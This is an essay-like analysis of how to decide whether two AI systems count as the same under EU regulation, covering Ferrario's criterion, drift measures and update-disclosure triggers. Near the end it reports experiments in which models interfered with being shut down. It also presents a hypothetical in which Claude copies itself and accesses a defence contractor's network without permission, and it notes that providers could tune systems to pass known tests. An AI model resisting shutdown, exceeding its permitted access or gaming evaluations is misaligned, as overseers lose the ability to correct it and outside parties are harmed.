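Ferrario argues that the AI Act already contains most of his criterion for whether a system stays the same over time. The intended purpose corresponds to the techno-function, and the requirements a provider must meet before selling a high-risk system correspond to the profile. A substantial modification marks where the old system ends and a new one begins. In his view, the Act lacks only an exact way to combine the separate measurements into one level.

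He finds no explicit criterion in the Act for whether two systems are the same at one time. The Act largely leaves the question to other EU laws on particular products, some of which contain similar criteria. For example, a company can skip certain trials if its medicine is "essentially similar" to one already authorised. The maker of a medical device can rely on clinical data from an "equivalent" device if it shows that the two are alike technically, biologically and clinically. However, these criteria apply to whole products and may not suit an AI component inside one. They also do not help with stand-alone high-risk systems, such as a program that marks exams.

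This gap matters when one system causes a serious incident and authorities must decide whether to withdraw a similar system that a reseller offers under another name. It also matters to public buyers, as in the airport case. The 2026 exemption for further units of the same "type and model" also raises the question of whether two systems count as the same.

He proposes that officials check in turn whether the two systems have the same purpose, the same profile and the same current level, and stop at the first difference. If all three match, they should record which evidence about each system also applies to the other, how long the finding is valid and what would make them check again.

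### Tolerances and steps

Ferrario's formal definition requires the two systems to have equal levels, and so does the 2026 paper. In the introduction to the 2025 paper, he writes that the levels must be "compatible", which suggests that a small difference would not matter. But he rejects tolerances of this kind in an appendix, because they can make one system the same as a second, and the second the same as a third, without making the first the same as the third. Identity does not allow this. For example, suppose a certifier treats two versions of a chatbot as the same if the rates at which they refuse harmful requests differ by at most 2 points. If the chatbot refuses 95% of these requests in January, 93.5% in February and 92% in March, the February version matches the other two, but the January and March versions differ by 3 points and do not match each other.

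Requiring exactly equal refusal rates would avoid the contradiction, but the chatbot would then become a new system if its rate fell from 95% to 94.9%. Ferrario instead divides the level into a few broad steps, and a system that changes slightly within a step still counts as the same one. The 2026 paper illustrates this with three steps that depend on both accuracy and safety, and recommends considering a new assessment when a system moves from one step to another. If a boundary lies at 93%, the January and February versions are the same system and the March version is a new one. This avoids the contradiction, and because the boundary is fixed, a long series of small losses eventually crosses it.

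The boundary is still arbitrary, as with AILuminate's grades, and measurement error can put a system on the wrong side of it. If a chatbot's true rate is 93.5% and an evaluator tests it with 1,000 requests, her result will fall below 93% about a quarter of the time. She could then conclude that an unchanged chatbot had become a different one. A result that crosses the boundary is a reasonable signal to test again, but it is weak evidence that the system is no longer the same one.

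Ferrario's treatment of repairs does not fully match his definition. He describes a fitness app whose level falls because a fault gives some users worse workout plans. Engineers replace the model, and the level returns to its original value under the same profile. Ferrario says the original app did not persist, so the company has some justification for selling the repaired one as new. But the diachronic criterion compares only two moments. The function, profile and level are the same before the fault and after the repair, so by the formula it is the same app. He does say that the criteria rely on a continuous path between the two moments. If the level has to stay the same along the whole path, the repaired app is new, but the definition would need to include that condition.

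### Changes that cancel out

A single number can also stay the same while the scores behind it change in opposite directions. Suppose the pharmacy calculates its chatbot's level by averaging the share of dangerous drug combinations it warns about and the share of harmless questions it answers. If warnings fall from 96% to 86% while answers rise from 84% to 94%, the average remains 90%. Under Ferrario's criterion it is still the same chatbot, although it now misses 14 dangerous combinations in every 100 instead of 4.

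Ferrario accepts this consequence. In one of his examples, two parcel-sorting machines use different models and may differ in accuracy, reliability and safety. If their overall levels are equal, they count as the same sorting robot. He adds that the warehouse's managers find this hard to accept because the machines cost different amounts to design and maintain.

In the 2026 paper, he argues that a regulator who monitored every contract separately would raise too many alarms over small deviations. He compares the level to the roadworthiness certificates and star ratings that summarise many safety checks on a car. A star rating is useful for comparing cars, but a car with broken brakes fails a roadworthiness inspection even if its seat belts are excellent.

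The account lets designers choose how to calculate the level, so they could adopt a similar rule and set it to 0 whenever a system breaks a critical contract. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) does something like this when scoring whole deployed systems. It puts a price on failures such as a mistaken refund, but sets a separate limit on the probability of each severe failure, such as a dangerous clinical error. A system that exceeds this limit cannot make up for it by being cheaper or more useful.

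### Unrelated products with the same profile

Suppose two pharmacies launch chatbots on the same day, one built on model M and the other on another company's model. Under Ferrario's criterion, the chatbots are one system if their techno-functions, contracts and levels are the same. He intends this result, because he wants systems with different components to be able to count as the same. He also allows the techno-function to be described in more detail, for instance by specifying the kind of model. That could put the two chatbots in different kinds, but whether they counted as the same system would then depend on how much detail someone chose to include.

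The result is less strange if the criterion is about types. Geach could call the chatbots the same system but different products, while Wiggins's principles would make them two products of one type. Even as a rule about types, the criterion can group products badly when something goes wrong. If researchers find a hidden fault in M's weights, the authorities need to examine other products built on M, whatever their profiles, but the other pharmacy's chatbot may not have the fault.

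The profile also covers only the properties that someone thought to list. If it listed only answer quality, a quantised copy that kept its quality but lost most of its refusals could count as the same system as the original.

The criterion is also of limited use to an evaluator who wants to avoid repeating tests, because she has to run the tests on an untested chatbot to find out whether it has the same level as a tested one. She may then be able to reuse other evidence, such as documents about known failures, but she needs a reason to think that this evidence depends on the function and the contracts, and not on some other part of the system that differs.

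### Where the weights came from

Under a simpler criterion, two systems are the same if their weights come from the same training run. This is roughly the European Commission's rule for general-purpose models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would be one system under this criterion, but Ferrario's criterion would separate them if Fable's profile contained a commitment to block help with cyberattacks and Mythos's did not.

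Tracing two products to a shared origin helps establish which developer should keep the model's records and which products to check when someone finds a fault in the weights. It does not show whether the two products behave alike.

### How many outcomes changed

Abbas and colleagues measure changes in behaviour directly. They sort a system's responses into a few outcomes, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Their measure of drift is:

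drift = probability that the old and new versions give different outcomes for the same request

To measure drift, an evaluator runs both versions on a fixed set of requests and calculates the share they handle differently. This detects changes that cancel out in an average. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, an updated chatbot answers 30 it used to decline and declines 30 it used to answer. The drift is 6%, even though the share of declined requests is unchanged.

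Abbas and colleagues point out that drift is not necessarily bad, since an update may correct earlier mistakes. The drift measure identifies requests that someone should inspect, but it misses changes in what an answer contains. If the old version gave the right dose of a medicine and the new one gives the wrong dose, both count as "answered", so that request adds nothing to the drift. The researchers therefore recommend scoring the answers for correctness as well.

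The formula treats each version's outcome as fixed, but a model that picks its words partly by chance may answer a request once and decline it the next time. If it answers a borderline request 80% of the time, two runs of the same version will give different outcomes in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. An evaluator should run the old version twice to find out how much of the drift is due to chance.

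Drift shows how much behaviour has changed and where, but a limit on drift would not work as an identity criterion. Treating versions with less than 5% drift as one system would lead to the same contradiction as the 2-point tolerance. Abbas and colleagues also compare each version only with the one before it, so twelve updates with 1% drift each could together change the outcome for up to 12% of requests.

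### Which changes create which duties

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for updates that do not depend on whether the updated system is the same one. Different kinds of change would trigger different duties for the provider:

| Trigger | Kind of change | Provider's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score moves past a set threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability appears | Evaluate the system again in full |
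| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, the document search, the available tools or the rules that decide which model answers | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

These triggers specify what a provider has to do after a change, while an identity criterion only determines whether two systems count as the same. Under the triggers, a new line in the system prompt requires a short notice, and a new ability to help with weapons requires a full evaluation. If the new line also made the system refuse far fewer harmful requests, it would set off the capability trigger too.

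The component trigger would have required xAI to disclose the instructions it added to Grok on 7 July 2025. Depending on the disclosure deadline, the notice might have come only after the offensive posts, but it would still have helped outsiders find their cause.

Numerical precision is not on the list of components, and Abraham and Bucknall classify quantisation as a change to the model. A provider that switched to a 4-bit copy might therefore have no duty to disclose the switch unless the tests for capability or drift detected a difference. Those tests would have to cover the behaviour that quantisation might damage.

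Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours matter most. They acknowledge that a provider could tune its system to do well on the known tests even if the system changed in other ways. Changing the tests regularly, or letting outside evaluators keep some secret, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The proposal is meant mainly for companies that run models for customers. It does not yet cover people who download weights and change them, such as the maker of a free 4-bit copy.

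### Who is responsible and which agent acted

Identity also matters for legal responsibility. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AI models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one or more of these AIs used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

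Thin identity, in their terms, connects each action of an AI to a responsible human whom a court could hold liable. Investigators need to trace the action well enough to avoid blaming the wrong person, but they do not need a theory of how many agents took part.

Thick identity separates the AIs themselves into agents with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their AIs do, so the law may have to deter the AIs directly, for example by taking away money or computing power that they need for their goals. They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both twins are content as long as either succeeds, the law has to treat them as a single agent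 and punish both.

Two copies of a model might pursue one common goal, or each might care only about the task in its own conversation, and their shared weights may not show which is true. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which AI models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. Models that already interfered did so more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. But these models were also told that they would never run again, which may have increased resistance by drawing attention to the shutdown.

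Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans own and AIs run. The company could own property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official actions would need its digital certificate. Investigators could use the certificate to find the human owners, which provides thin identity. For thick identity, the proposal relies on incentives. An AI that manages the company's money and computing power would have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Companies whose AIs chose badly would tend to fail, and those that survived would behave like single agents. This prediction assumes that AIs have fairly stable goals and can recognise the same goals in other AIs.

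Such a company could replace every model it used and remain the same company, just as an ordinary firm can replace all its staff. If it ran the pharmacy's chatbot, a customer who received dangerous advice would know whom to sue. But she could not tell from the company's identity whether the evaluator had tested the configuration of the chatbot that advised her.
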